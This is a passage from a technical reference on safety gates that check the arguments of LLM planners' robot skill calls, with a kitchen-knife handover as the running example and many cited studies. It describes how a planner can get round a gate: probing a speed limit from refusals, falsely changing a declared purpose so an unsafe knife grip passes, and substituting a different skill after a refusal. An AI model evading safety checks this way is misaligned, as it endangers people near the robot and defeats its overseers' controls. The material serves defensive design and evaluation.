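| Gemma4:31b | Yes | 90% | 83% |

Without templates, Gemma failed 30 tasks. In 22, the gate accepted the tree but an error occurred when the robot ran it, for example when the robot tried to grasp something with its gripper already full. In three others, the tree ran to the end without achieving the goal. The gate caught only the remaining five. Templates helped Gemma mainly by giving it a correct structure for searches. Its success rate on tasks such as looking for bread in two places and putting it on the table rose from 0% to 58%.

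In the study, the gate returned an explanation of each fault in a refused tree, and the model could try again up to five times. Across the main set and a second set with reworded instructions, Gemma's first attempt was invalid in 24 of 220 trials, and it repaired only 10 of those trees. Sonnet's first attempt was invalid in two trials, and it corrected both. On a real wheeled robot, the gate rejected three first attempts, and both models repaired all their faulty trees.

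Salfity and colleagues then made ten requests that the robot had no skills for, such as speaking or counting objects, so the right response was to decline. In simulation, Sonnet declined seven requests and Gemma declined five. On the real robot, which had fewer skills, both declined seven. In most of the other cases, the model wrote a valid plan for a similar task that the robot could do. When asked to call the elevator, for instance, the model planned for the robot to drive somewhere and wait.

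The gate accepted such plans because every skill and argument in them was valid. To detect the substitution, it would have needed to compare the plan with the original request. Salfity and colleagues propose having the model summarise its plan in plain language before the robot runs it, though they haven't tested this. A user who reads "drive to the elevator and wait" can see that the plan doesn't include pressing the button.

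A kitchen robot could make a similar substitution after a refusal. Suppose the gate refuses a `hand_over` call because the contract forbids handing knives to children. The planner might then call `place` to put the knife on the worktop in front of the child. Setting the knife down would be a good alternative for an adult, and a contract that covers only `hand_over` can't distinguish the two cases. The contract for `place` needs its own rule about who can reach the spot.

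### What should a refusal say?

*BT-Agent* (Hübel, Lilja and colleagues, 2026) tested how much failure messages help. It used four models from the Qwen3.5 family, most of them small enough to run on a robot, on 161 tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object and photographing it. Normally, a skill that refused to start or stopped early returned the condition that had failed. When it returned only its name and a status, the success rate fell by 2 to 6 percentage points. The rate fell from 58.0% to 52.6% for the model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and from 62.5% to 60.5% for the one with 27 billion.

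The gain is modest but worthwhile, because the robot's software already has the information and can supply it without an extra call to the model. The messages also covered failures during a motion, so refusals account for only part of the gain.

The format of the calls mattered more. When the models had to write each action as a line of text instead of a structured call with separate fields, success fell to 44.3% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 54.7% for the 27-billion-parameter one. But a strict format doesn't always help. Tuzov and colleagues had a Qwen 3.5 model of the same size write plans for a fleet of robots. On a local computer, 87.3% of its plans passed their checks when the software left the format open, but only 19.1% passed when the request imposed a schema. The smaller 4-billion-parameter model did better with the schema, at 77.7% compared with 70.0%. These plans were nested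 trees, which are harder to write than single calls, and the paper doesn't establish why the results differed so much. Developers should therefore test a schema with the model and software the robot will use.

A good message also makes clear whether the planner can fix the problem. Hübel and colleagues tested several refusals on a four-legged Spot robot, three times each. In one, the robot refused to press something because it hadn't yet surveyed its surroundings. The planner carried out the survey and tried again. In another, the robot refused to drive because its simulated battery was at 9%. The planner reported the problem and gave up the task, which was right because no other argument would have charged the battery.

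The same distinction applies to the knife:

```
field      speed
problem    0.40 is above the limit for a knife
limit      0.25 m/s
retry      yes, with a lower speed

field      recipient
problem    person_2 is a child, and object is a knife
retry      no, ask an adult
```

Retries often help, as they did for the pouring robot and VeBot, but the gate needs to limit them. *ROSClaw* had no automatic way to end a loop of refused commands. Hübel and colleagues tried an optional watchdog, which ended a task after several equivalent failures or when the model had written too much. With the smallest model, the watchdog cut the text produced in the longest runs by about a third, while the success rate hardly changed (50.7% with the watchdog, 51.6% without).

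*Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) limits retries more strictly. After rejecting a plan, the system sends the model the current scene, the actions already completed and one line of feedback. If the model returns the same output after one retry, the trial ends. The system also allows at most 11 calls to the model per trial.

When the retries run out, the robot still needs to do something safe. In *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026), the response depends on the reason for the refusal. If a robot's predicted motion leaves its safe corridor, the system plans again. If two robots would come too close, or the model's output is malformed, the robots hold their positions. A kitchen robot holding a knife would switch to its fixed routine for stopping safely.

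### Asking a person

A person can settle questions that the planner can't, such as whether the household allows a particular teenager to use knives. Asking takes the person's time and attention. If the gate refused 48 of every 1,000 calls, as in the earlier detector example, a robot that makes 50 calls a day would ask roughly 17 questions a week.

Schroder and colleagues found a related drawback in a study with 35 people, who used three versions of their system. The first hid the robot's plan, the second showed its main steps, and the third also let participants inspect and edit every detail. Participants felt more in control with the third version than with the first (3.50 versus 3.15 on a five-point scale), but they found it more demanding than the second (workload scores of 37.9 and 29.9). The amount of the task they completed did not differ significantly between versions.

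The extra workload was statistically significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table. Some participants found the details unnecessary there because the camera had already located the objects correctly. Reviewing a whole plan is more work than answering one question, so these results don't show how people would respond to a gate. But they suggest that a gate should ask about one concrete choice, such as "The knife's handle is covered. Shall I put it on the worktop?", instead of showing the person all five arguments.

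The contract also has to state which rules a person can override. An adult might reasonably approve an object that the detector can't name, but nobody should be able to let the robot move a knife faster than the limit just because it asked at a busy moment. If the person making the request is a child, the robot has to ask someone else for approval.

### Can refusals teach a planner to get around a rule?

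A refusal message that helps a planner correct a mistake also shows it which values will pass. For a speed limit, this is mostly harmless. If the limit is 0.25 m/s, a planner that learns this and always sends 0.25 is still using a speed the designer has accepted. Leaving the limit out of the message wouldn't keep it hidden for long. There are 46 values between 0.05 and 0.50 m/s in steps of 0.01, so a planner that halved the remaining range with each call could find the limit in about six attempts.

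The risk is greater when a rule depends on something the planner itself declares. The example contract for `pick` says that the robot must hold a knife by the blade if the purpose is a handover. Suppose the planner asks to pick up the knife by the handle, and the gate refuses and explains the rule. The planner now has two ways to get the call accepted:

```
refused     pick(knife_2, "handle", "hand_over")

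repair      pick(knife_2, "blade",  "hand_over")
evasion     pick(knife_2, "handle", "put_away")
```

The second change makes the call valid without making the handover safe. If the robot can't find a stable grip on the blade, the planner may change the purpose simply because that is the first thing that works. The separate check in `hand_over` would catch this, but only after the robot had picked up the knife the wrong way round. Vaguer messages would also hinder the correct repair, so it is better to base rules on facts that the planner can't edit, such as the object's class in the scene record or the user's original request.

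None of these studies measures how often refusals lead to evasion. *ROSClaw* found fewer refusals when the model could see the limits, but that would happen whether the model became more careful or just learned what the gate accepts. Hübel and colleagues showed that detailed messages help models finish tasks, but did not examine how the models changed their refused calls. Researchers could measure evasion by giving a planner the same unsafe requests and refusing them with a bare "no", the name of the faulty argument, or the full rule. They would then record whether the planner's next call corrected the fault, changed a declared purpose, or used a different skill to reach the same result.

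## Which hazards do argument checks catch, and which pass through them?

A gate can stop a hazard only if the arguments and the scene record show the danger at the time of the call and someone has written a rule against it. It therefore stops malformed calls and excessive speeds every time, but misses dangers that come from an earlier call, a later event or a fact not in the scene record.

The example contract deals with ten knife hazards as follows:

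| Hazard | What would reveal it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The speed is a word, or a field is missing | The call | Caught reliably |
| The speed is 2 m/s | The call | Caught reliably |
| The scene record has no such knife | The call and the recorded names | Caught reliably |
| The skill doesn't accept knives | The object's true class | Caught if perception is right |
| The blade will point at the person | The knife's true direction and the hand's position | Caught if perception is right |
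| An earlier call made this one dangerous | The robot's previous actions | Missed |
| The robot offers a cleaver instead of a paring knife | What the person meant | Missed |
| The recipient is a child | The recipient's age | Missed |
| Someone steps in front of the blade | Measurements during the motion | Missed |
| Many small pushes add up to an injury | A running total | Missed |

The checks in the first three rows compare the call with fixed values or a list of names, so a poor camera image can't change the result. The next two depend on the object detector, which may mistake a knife for a spoon or the blade for the handle.

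A designer can make the gate catch some of the hazards it misses. For example, it can catch the danger to the child if the contract has a rule about recipients and the scene record includes their ages. But no rule on the arguments can catch the danger to the person who steps in later, because that danger doesn't exist yet when the gate checks the call.

### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Suppose someone asks the robot to get the washing-up ready, and the planner makes two calls:

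```
place(knife_2, sink)
fill(sink, "soapy water")
```

A `place` call that puts a blade in a sink and a `fill` call that adds soapy water are each harmless alone, but together they hide the blade under foam, where someone washing up may grab it. The gate misses this hazard because the sink has no water in it when `place` is checked, and the arguments to `fill` specify only a sink and a liquid.

The scene record can reveal the danger if it still lists the knife in the sink. A designer who thinks of this case can add a condition that `fill` must not cover a sharp object. `place` needs a matching condition, since the robot could also fill the sink first and then put the knife in. The drawback is that the record has to keep track of objects the camera can no longer see. If a person takes the knife out while the robot is looking elsewhere, the gate will block `fill` even though the sink is empty.

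Rules about dangerous situations are easier to maintain than rules about particular sequences of skills. A library of 20 skills has 400 ordered pairs and 8,000 ordered triples, far more than a designer could review one by one.

Other sequences are harmful because a call is missing. After slicing an onion, the robot may leave the knife on the edge of the worktop and go to answer the door. The gate has nothing to refuse. *RoboSafe* (2025), a safeguard for robots directed by vision-language models, handles such cases with three kinds of rule about the order of actions:

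- A prerequisite must already have happened, such as taking a fork out of the microwave before turning it on.
- An obligation must follow within a set number of steps, such as turning off the stove after using it.
- An adjacent action must follow immediately.

If the robot breaks one of these rules, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then returns to the original plan. A designer could require the robot to put the knife away within two calls of using it. Two calls may take ten seconds or ten minutes, so a real robot would do better with a timer. Either limit can interrupt a more urgent task, such as taking a boiling pan off the hob.

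In RoboSafe, a vision-language model infers the rules about order from the user's instruction. If the model misses a hazard, the system has no rule for it. Handwritten rules avoid this problem for hazards the designer has thought of.

### Many small pushes

A limit on the distance of each push doesn't limit the total distance an object moves. Suppose the robot makes room on the worktop by moving a knife block, and the contract allows up to 3 cm per push. If the centre of the block is 14 cm from the edge, five 3 cm pushes towards the edge will tip it onto the floor. A check on where each push will leave the block would stop the fifth push without needing a record of the earlier ones.

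Argument checks on individual calls can miss harm from repeated contact with a person. Suppose a robot handing over a knife presses the handle into someone's palm with 10 N for half a second, and tries again whenever the person fails to take it. Each attempt is far below the pain limits for a hand, but dozens of attempts could hurt someone with arthritis. The knife and hand may be in the same position every time, so only a running total distinguishes the fiftieth attempt from the first.

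```
one attempt     10 N × 0.5 s = 5 newton-seconds
budget          at most 50 newton-seconds per person in 10 minutes
result          ten attempts pass, and the gate refuses the eleventh
```

The gate has to add up contact with the same person across all skills. Otherwise, a planner could reset the total to zero by switching from `hand_over` to `guide_arm`. The total also has to persist when the software restarts. The budget here is invented, and current standards contain little guidance on setting a real one.

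A simpler rate limit, such as three attempts a minute, needs no force measurement. It would still delay the fourth spoon for a person setting the table, unless it counted only failed attempts.

### The wrong knife or the wrong person

Suppose the user asks for the paring knife but the planner passes the cleaver's identifier. The scene record correctly lists the cleaver as a knife, the speed is 0.2 m/s, and the handle points toward the user. The call meets every condition because the contract doesn't check whether the object is the one the user wanted.

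The gate would need the user's original request as well as the call to catch this error. It could then compare "paring knife" with the object's recorded type and size, provided the record distinguishes paring knives from cleavers. A request such as "the good one" needs a language model to interpret it, and the model's answer is less dependable than a range check. The robot can also ask, "The small knife with the black handle?", which takes the person a few seconds whenever several knives fit the request.

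For the child, the contract needs a recipient rule:

```
if sharp(object) is "yes" or "unknown":
    age_group(recipient) is "adult"
```

The rule is short, but it requires the scene record to include an age group for everyone in the room. If the robot estimates age from height, it may treat a short adult as a child and a tall twelve-year-old as an adult. Recognising registered household members is more accurate for them, but the robot has to store their face data, and visitors' age groups remain unknown. The robot refuses to give knives to anyone whose age group is unknown under the rule above, which is cautious but will annoy some guests.

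If an adult and a child cross paths, the tracking software may also swap their identifiers, so `person_1` now refers to the child. The robot should therefore check the recipient again just before it lets go of the knife.

### A person steps in after the check

At 0.25 m/s, the robot takes 2.4 seconds to carry a knife 60 centimetres. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s covers 3.6 metres in that time, enough to cross many kitchens. Even if the room was clear when the gate approved the call, a person may be in front of the blade before the motion ends, so the robot needs a monitor while it moves.

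Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, compared their system, which checks actions before and during execution, with five alternatives in 1,000 randomised simulation trials. The methods that enforced rules were about equally good at stopping forbidden actions before they began. During execution, Qin and colleagues' system detected 61.3% of violations and the alternatives detected none. When conditions changed during a run, the robot carried on unsafely in 22.2% of cases, down from 100%.

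A monitor sometimes wastes time by stopping the robot needlessly, because many changes in a room don't affect whether an action is safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) studies this problem in software agents, whose information can go out of date between a check and an action. It measures how often a guard blocks an action that is still safe, and cites earlier monitors that raised an alarm on 29.3% of harmless runs. A kitchen robot that stopped at any movement would seldom finish a handover, so its monitor should track only what affects safety, such as who is within reach of the blade. Stopping can also be unsafe, since a robot that freezes may leave the blade in someone's way.

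### Sorting two published sets of hazards

Published collections of household hazards give a wider sample than the knife example. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) contains 450 hazardous tasks for a simulated robot and 300 safe ones for comparison. The paper prints twelve hazardous examples, such as putting a fork into a toaster that is on. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has household scenarios built around 30 safety principles, such as turning off a burner before cleaning it.

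The table below sorts all twelve examples and all 30 principles by this test. The sorting is original to this reference and assumes that the designer has written the necessary rule and that the scene record is complete and correct.

| Does the hazard show when the robot makes the call? | SafeAgentBench examples | IS-Bench principles |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in the call alone | 0 | 0 |
| Yes, in the call and the scene record | 10 | 13 |
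| No, because the danger is a missing later action | 2 | 14 |
| No, because the skill has no argument for it | 0 | 2 |
| No, because it depends on people during the motion | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 30 |

A gate could stop ten of the SafeAgentBench examples. For seven of them, it needs only the classes of the objects, as with the fork and the toaster. For the other three, it needs more detail, such as whether a candle the robot is about to throw is lit. The gate would miss two examples, leaving the fridge open and leaving a tap running.

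The 13 IS-Bench principles that a gate could enforce include keeping hot liquids out of the fridge and putting fragile objects on low surfaces. The 14 in the next row include turning off the stove, closing cupboards and drying a wet floor. Seven of these 14 concern where to store things and are borderline, because a gate can refuse a call that puts bleach next to the bread but can't make the robot put away bleach it has left out. Counting these seven as catchable raises the total from 13 to 20.

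The two principles in the fourth row are to avoid using excessive force on glass and to avoid overfilling a pan. All 18 skills in IS-Bench take only objects as arguments, so a call contains no force or volume to check. A contract could easily cover both hazards if the skills had arguments for force and volume.

Argument checks look more effective when we count principles than when we count individual risks. Of the 388 risks in IS-Bench, 75.8%, or about 294, require the robot to do something after the risky action. An argument check can catch a few of these, when the robot chooses a bad place for an object, but most involve a step the robot might leave out.

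SafeAgentBench gives more favourable results because most of its examples order the robot to do something harmful, so the harm appears as a call. Five of the twelve also depend on skills named `dirty`, `throw` or `break`, which a designer can leave out of the library, preventing those hazards without any argument check. IS-Bench places its hazards in ordinary chores, which are probably closer to what a household robot will face.

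Neither set tests much of the `hand_over` contract. IS-Bench doesn't simulate people moving around, and it tests its two principles about sharp objects only by asking models to name the risks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes that such benchmarks still mostly run in household simulators and seldom resemble real deployments. These benchmarks provide little evidence about limits on speed, force or orientation.

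### How often planners avoid the hazards themselves

A check adds little if the planner already avoids the hazard, so the planner's own record matters. Lu and colleagues gave each model one of three prompts. The mildest was a general reminder to consider safety. The second told the model to list the risks before planning, and the third stated the exact safety conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro got these results:

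| Prompt | Tasks completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken before a risky action | Precautions taken afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% | 90.5% |
| List the risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |
| Exact conditions | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% | 89.0% |

With only a general reminder, the model usually turned off the stove but seldom checked for flammable objects nearby before turning it on. Argument checks could help most with such missed precautions, because they can refuse a call that lacks one. They can't supply a later step that the model omits, such as turning the stove off.

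However, the gate may miss the same objects as the planner if the gate's scene record comes from similar perception. When Lu and colleagues drew boxes around the objects in the image, the share of risks that Gemini 2.5 Pro named before planning rose from 47.8% to 65.7%, which suggests that the model had overlooked some objects.

Newer models still have trouble with such tasks. In *BeSafe-Bench* (2026), GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, completed 25% of the household planning tasks safely and 41% unsafely. In another 29%, it caused a hazard without completing the task.

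Robot planners can also follow direct orders to do harm. Yin and colleagues tested nine planner designs, all running on GPT-4. The most cautious refused 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks, and the riskiest carried out 69% by one measure. Replacing GPT-4 with other models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, made less difference than changing the planner's design.

### What happens when rules are added

AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules about what an agent may do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, tested it on SafeAgentBench. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. In plain words, one of their rules is:

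```
when    the robot is about to pour
if      the target is not on the list of things that may get wet
then    stop
```

This is an argument check on the object class, with a permitted list. It lets the robot water a houseplant but not a laptop.

Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous tasks in nine of the ten categories, at rates from 15% for electric shock to 79% for breaking and dropping things. With rules, the rate was 0% in every category. The share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. False refusals are a likely cause, but completion rates don't distinguish them from other failures.

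Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the dataset's own descriptions of the risks. The 0% therefore shows that short rules can describe these hazards, but not that a designer would have thought of them in advance.

In another of their experiments, which tests that more directly, OpenAI's o1 model wrote ten rules after seeing 25 of 250 hazardous cases, and the researchers tried the rules on the rest. The paper's summary reports a precision of 95.56%, meaning almost every alarm was justified, and a recall of 70.96%, meaning the rules caught about 71% of the hazards. But in one of the paper's tables, 95.56% is the share of hazardous cases stopped. The rules therefore missed either about 4% or about 29% of the new cases, and the higher figure is the safer one for a designer to plan for.

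RoboSafe targets hazards that fixed rules tend to miss, including those that depend on the order of actions. It reports 36.8% fewer hazardous actions than the leading alternatives, with task performance close to the original.

A language model can also judge each action without written rules, but it may raise many false alarms. In *EMBGuard* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as a guard on IS-Bench tasks that required a precaution. Its recall was 88.2%, but its precision was only 22.2%, or about 3.5 false alarms for every correct alarm. (The paper's combined score doesn't follow from these two figures, so they may be slightly off.) Yin and colleagues found a similar problem when GPT-4 inspected each step of a plan. GPT-4 stopped some hazardous tasks but also rejected many safe ones, and it hardly helped with long tasks.

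Written rules are more precise, but a guard model covers hazards that nobody has written down. A designer could combine them by using the rules to refuse calls and the model's alarms to trigger a second check or a question to the user.

### Measuring misses and false refusals

AgentSpec's comparison with and without rules is close to a direct test of a gate, but its rules concern objects and actions. Huang and colleagues' RoboColiseum test replaced strict checks of arm poses with approximate motion, but it didn't measure safety. Neither study isolates the effect of limits on speed, force and orientation.

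Researchers could run such an experiment in simulation by giving the same planner several hundred kitchen tasks, in pairs that differ in one fact, such as whether the recipient is an adult or a child. A good contract allows one task in each pair and refuses the other, so a gate that refuses everything gets no credit. The researchers would repeat the tasks with no gate, with the full contract, and with one group of conditions removed at a time.

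In a further set of runs, the gate would record its decision but let the simulated robot carry out the call anyway. Researchers could then see whether each refused call would have caused harm:

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gate would refuse | Caught (a) | False refusal (b) |
| Gate would accept | Missed (c) | Correctly accepted (d) |

```
miss rate             c / (a + c)
false refusal rate    b / (b + d)
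precision             a / (a + b)
```

Researchers have to define harm by what happens in the simulator, for example by the blade's speed and its distance from the person. If they count a call as dangerous only when the gate refuses it, as in *ROSClaw*, the miss rate is zero by definition.

They also need to compare harm per task, because a planner may respond to a refusal by causing the same harm in another way, and to allow for incompetent planners. Yin and colleagues estimated the effect of incompetence by comparing hazardous tasks with safe ones of similar difficulty. If a planner completes 60% of the safe tasks that it accepts and 45% of the hazardous ones, they attribute the 15-point difference to deliberate avoidance of danger. Another 40% of the hazardous tasks fail because of poor planning, so those failures would be a poor reason to call the planner safe.

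A gate that misses nothing in a small test may still miss hazardous calls in use. If it misses none of 300 independent hazardous calls, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. At one hazardous call a day, a 1% miss rate would mean three or four misses a year.

Finding false refusals requires checking refusals against the purpose of the rule as well as its wording. *NOMOS* (2026) turned written company policies into rules for customer-service agents. Its gate refused 228 airline calls, all of which a separate reference set of rules also prohibited. However, a closer review of a sample found four false refusals, all of cabin upgrades that the written policy allowed. Another eleven refusals in the sample were justified, but for reasons missing from the gate's rules, such as the price or the payment method.

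Refusing a robot's skill call for the wrong reason can be dangerous. Suppose the planner tries to hand a knife to a child at 0.4 m/s, and the contract limits speed but not who can receive the object. The check refuses the call because it is too fast, and a researcher may count it as caught. The planner then lowers the speed to 0.25 m/s, the call passes, and the robot hands the child the knife.

### A dependable lower layer or false confidence?

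The main reason to use contracts is that they don't depend on the planner's judgement. A persuasive instruction can't change whether 0.4 exceeds a limit of 0.25. Language models, by contrast, often accept hazardous household tasks, and models used as guards may raise several false alarms for each real hazard.

Checks that use only the call are dependable, but they may cover few of the published hazards. None of the 42 hazards sorted above could be detected from the call alone. Those that a gate could catch also required a correct scene record, which comes from perception that can fail. The count understates what range checks can catch, because the skills in both benchmarks take no speed or force arguments.

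Argument checks may give people false confidence. A log of 10,000 accepted calls looks like evidence of safety, even if the contract has no rule for the hazard that matters. Parents may stop watching the robot when it carries knives. An installer who trusts the knife rule may raise the controller's speed limit so that cups arrive sooner, which makes a failure of the argument check more dangerous.

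Defenders of contracts can answer that these are reasons to describe a contract accurately, not to leave it out. The developer can publish the contract's measured miss rate and the hazards it doesn't cover, and describe an accepted call as "within limits" instead of "safe". This helps installers more than families, because installers have to document the risks, while a visitor who reaches for the knife has probably never seen the list of uncovered hazards.
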